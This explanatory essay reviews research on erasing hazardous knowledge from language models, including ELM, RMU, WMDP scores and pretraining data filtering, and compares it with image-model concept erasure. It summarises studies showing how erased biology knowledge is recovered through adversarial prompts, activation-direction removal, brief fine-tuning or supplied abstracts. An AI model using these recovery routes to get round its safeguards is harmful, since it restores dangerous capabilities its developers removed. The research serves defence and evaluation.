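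The EU's amended AI Act bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child abuse material from 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not cover prohibited practices, so a provider cannot avoid the ban just by releasing a system's weights. The Act does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Those cases fall under criminal law, and in March 2026 EU legislators were still negotiating rules to criminalise AI-made abuse material throughout the bloc, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*.

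A developer can do the least about misuse once a model's weights are public, which is a strong reason to filter, test and erase before release. Hosts can still limit misuse because they decide which files and apps to offer, and many people evidently prefer a website to running a model themselves. Only criminal law still applies to people who keep a model on their own computer, and enforcing it usually depends on someone discovering an image.

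## What the image results show about unlearning in language models

Developers of open-weight language models also lose control of a model once they publish it. Unlearning in a language model means changing the model after training so that it loses certain knowledge but keeps its other abilities. The idea grew out of European privacy law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and retraining a model for every request would cost too much. Researchers have since tried to remove hazardous knowledge too, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The usual test is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous topics. Random guessing would score about 25%.

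### From noise predictions to next words

ESD fine-tunes an image model towards negative guidance. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht et al., 2024), which shares two authors with the ESD paper, applies this idea to text in a method called ELM (Erasure of Language Memory).

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text so far. A sentence placed in front of a document therefore works like a label. After "Here is a text about biology", a chapter from a biology textbook becomes more probable and a financial news story less probable. By Bayes' rule, the more a label raises the probability of a text, the more strongly the model associates the text with that label.

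ELM uses two labels. One presents the writer as an expert in the unwanted subject, the other as a novice. For each next word w, the training target is

new P(w) ∝ P(w) · [P(w | novice) / P(w | expert)]^η

where every probability also depends on the preceding text and η sets the strength. Taking logarithms gives

log new P(w) = log P(w) − η[log P(w | expert) − log P(w | novice)] + constant

This is ESD's formula with the novice label in place of the empty prompt. Suppose the subject is Harry Potter and the next word names Harry's best friend. The model gives "Ron" 80% and "Tom" 20%. With the expert label it gives them 90% and 10%, and with the novice label 50% and 50%. At η = 1, the two words get weights of 0.8 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.44 and 0.2 × 0.5/0.1 = 1, so "Ron" falls to 31% and "Tom" rises to 69%. Gandikota and colleagues used η = 500, at which "Tom" would get almost all the probability.

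They trained a LoRA towards this target on short passages about the unwanted subject, with a second loss to keep the model's predictions on other text unchanged. Smaller models also needed a third loss to keep their writing fluent. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr wrote gibberish when asked about the erased subject. This problem is rare in image erasure, because a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a meaningless prompt.

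On the biology questions in WMDP, ELM cut Zephyr's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7%, and the much larger Llama 3 70B's from 82.4% to 33.7%. Accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell by about two points for both models. An automated search for adversarial prompts found none that worked on the erased model in 5,000 steps, though it found one for the original within 200.

### Low scores on ordinary questions

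Image models with a concept erased often pass tests that prompt for it by name but fail others. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tests language models for the same weakness. It counts unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge.

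They compared three treatments of Zephyr. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, pushes the model's internal activations towards a random direction when it processes hazardous text. NPO trains the model away from hazardous answers. DPO is ordinary safety training, which teaches the model to refuse. The table shows accuracy on the biology questions, where the untreated model scored 64.4%.

| Test | RMU | NPO | DPO |
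|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Adversarial text added to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| One direction removed from each layer's activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Training on 10 examples of permitted text | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

Earlier researchers had reported that adversarial prompts did not work against RMU, but they did work once Łucki and colleagues adapted the search for them to the way RMU works. Similarly, in image generators, concept inversion worked against steering methods once Pham and colleagues adapted it to them.

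This evidence is clearer than the image evidence in one respect. A single direction per layer can't contain the answers to more than a thousand separate questions, so those answers must still have been in the weights. In the image experiments, a learned word vector or an inverted latent can itself supply some of the concept's appearance.

When the researchers read answers from the model's intermediate layers, they reached 48.2% accuracy after safety training with DPO but only 31.8% after unlearning with RMU.

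### Training on something else

The last row of the table shows an effect similar to concept resurgence, in which fine-tuning an image generator on ten celebrities brought back a hundred others that had been erased. Here, fine-tuning on ten examples undid most of RMU's effect and lowered the model's MMLU score by less than two points. The permitted text contained none of the hazardous material but did include general biology, so it was related to what had been removed, as the new celebrities were to the erased ones. The image experiments did not settle whether training on unrelated material would have the same effect.

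In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on Wikipedia articles with no focus on biology. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

Their comparison also included models trained on data from which the researchers had filtered most of the hazardous text. Training these models further on the same Wikipedia articles did not increase their hazardous knowledge. When the researchers trained on hazardous text itself, the filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Most studies of relearning in image models lack a control model that never learned the concept, and the filtered models come close to being one.

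ELM may be harder to undo than RMU. Retraining ELM on the material used for erasure raised its accuracy on the biology questions only from 29.7% to 42.2%. In tests by Łucki and colleagues, retraining on five examples of such material raised RMU's accuracy to 62.4%. But the ELM result comes from the method's own developers, and the image methods usually did worse once other groups tested them.

### Damage to related knowledge

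MMLU averages can hide damage to neighbouring subjects, much as FID does in image models. If two of the 57 subjects each lost 30 points and all subjects counted equally, the average would drop by about one point. Gandikota and colleagues found that both ELM and RMU lowered accuracy on harmless subjects close to the erased ones, although ELM lowered it less.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured the pattern with medicine as the unwanted subject and biology as its closest neighbour. They trained language models of up to about a billion parameters on filtered text, then applied RMU to some of them. They measured the loss on correct answers to test questions, which is higher when the model assigns the correct answer a lower probability. Compared with training on unfiltered text, filtering alone raised the largest model's loss by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general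 subjects. Filtering and RMU together raised it by 4.69, 1.13 and 0.16.

### Why filtering held up better in text

Creţu and colleagues found that removing images of children from the training data gave almost no protection once someone fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues found the opposite for text. Their stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list they compiled from papers related to biological threats. This removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of related scientific text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

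Part of the difference is that an attacker needs only a handful of pictures to show an image model what a child or a new cartoon character looks like, since the model can draw the rest from what it already has. The answers to hundreds of virology questions would take more than a handful of papers to cover. The text filter also tended to remove too much, whereas the detector that Creţu and colleagues used missed many images of children.

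The measure matters as well. Glarou and Jaggi counted how much medical text a model had to train on before it predicted unseen medical papers as well as a model trained on everything:

| Defence | 113 million parameters | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.12 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 0.23 million |
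| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 1.58 million | 2.09 million |

By this measure, 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, were enough to defeat filtering. The gap between that and 305 million is too large for model size alone to explain. Predicting medical prose probably depends a good deal on its vocabulary and style, which a model learns quickly, while answering specific questions requires knowing the facts. *Deep Ignorance* is therefore a better guide to how long it takes to restore knowledge, and *DETER* is more useful for comparing defences.

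Results from protein language models are consistent with the image results. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the viral proteins removed from the pretraining data restored performance almost entirely, though larger models required more resources.

Token filtering removes single words instead of whole documents, because unwanted words often turn up in otherwise harmless documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). For the suppression in the last row, Glarou and Jaggi took one gradient ascent step after every 50 ordinary training steps, using some of the medical documents they had filtered out. Gradient ascent badly damaged unrelated concepts when Lu and colleagues applied it to a finished image model. When it was spread through pretraining, the largest language model lost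 little general ability, perhaps because ordinary training kept repairing the damage. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of that model's training text.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written by more than 30 researchers and lawyers, argues that filtering and unlearning aim at different results. It separates removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data, from suppression, which makes particular outputs less likely. By these definitions, nearly all concept erasure is suppression.

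Suppressing information in a model's output doesn't ensure that it has been removed, because it can stay in the weights. This matters when a law requires a company to delete someone's data, since a model that no longer produces a person's photographs may still contain them.

Removing something from a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce it either. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. But the data did include people's own photographs, some from places like Disney World, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces a recognisable Mickey. Developers could delete more data, but it is unclear where they should stop. To rule out Spiderman, they might delete pictures of people in Halloween costumes, then other comic books, then everything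 red and blue.

Users can also supply removed information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the abstract attached.

Bogen and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for reasonable efforts rather than perfect results, and that suppression is often what people actually want. Suppression suits an artist who objects to imitations better than one who objects to the use of her pictures in training. *Deep Ignorance*, which came out later, weakens one part of their case. A filter broad enough to cover a whole subject greatly reduced what the model could answer about it, with little visible harm to the model. But the test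 with abstracts confirms their point about prompts.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Viewers can see at once whether an image contains a concept, even if detectors sometimes misjudge it. A language model's knowledge has to be inferred from its answers, which can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest option in every WMDP biology question scores 46%, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other language models couldn't guess from the options alone. The 46% also casts some doubt on scores near 25%, the chance level. A model never trained on the subject could still use cues like option length, so an edited model that scores 29% may have lost the ability to process the questions at all.

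A language model can also build a harmful answer from harmless facts. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and nobody would want a model without that knowledge. Image models combine concepts too, but their developers can at least name the concepts involved. A language model may reason from facts that no one thought to list, and multiple-choice tests barely measure its ability to combine them.

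The harm also differs, because a fake nude of a real person does harm as soon as someone shares it, while a dangerous answer from a language model does harm only if the reader can act on it. That depends on what the reader already has. An innocuous detail may be all that a trained chemist still needs and useless to everyone else, so no test of the model alone can show how safe it is.

One can reasonably argue that the image results reveal little about language models. Many of the problems in Stable Diffusion came from editing the few small matrices that bring the prompt into the image generator, and language models have no separate component for this. Methods for language models are not easy to apply to image generators either. Shakibania and colleagues note that a word strongly limits what can follow it, whereas many visual tokens are interchangeable and thousands of them make sense only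 together.

The objection is much weaker for editing a finished model, because Łucki and colleagues found the same failures directly in language models, where they don't depend on cross-attention. The objection is right about filtering. Based on the study of children's images, one would expect a filtered language model to regain its knowledge almost at once, but in *Deep Ignorance* it did not.
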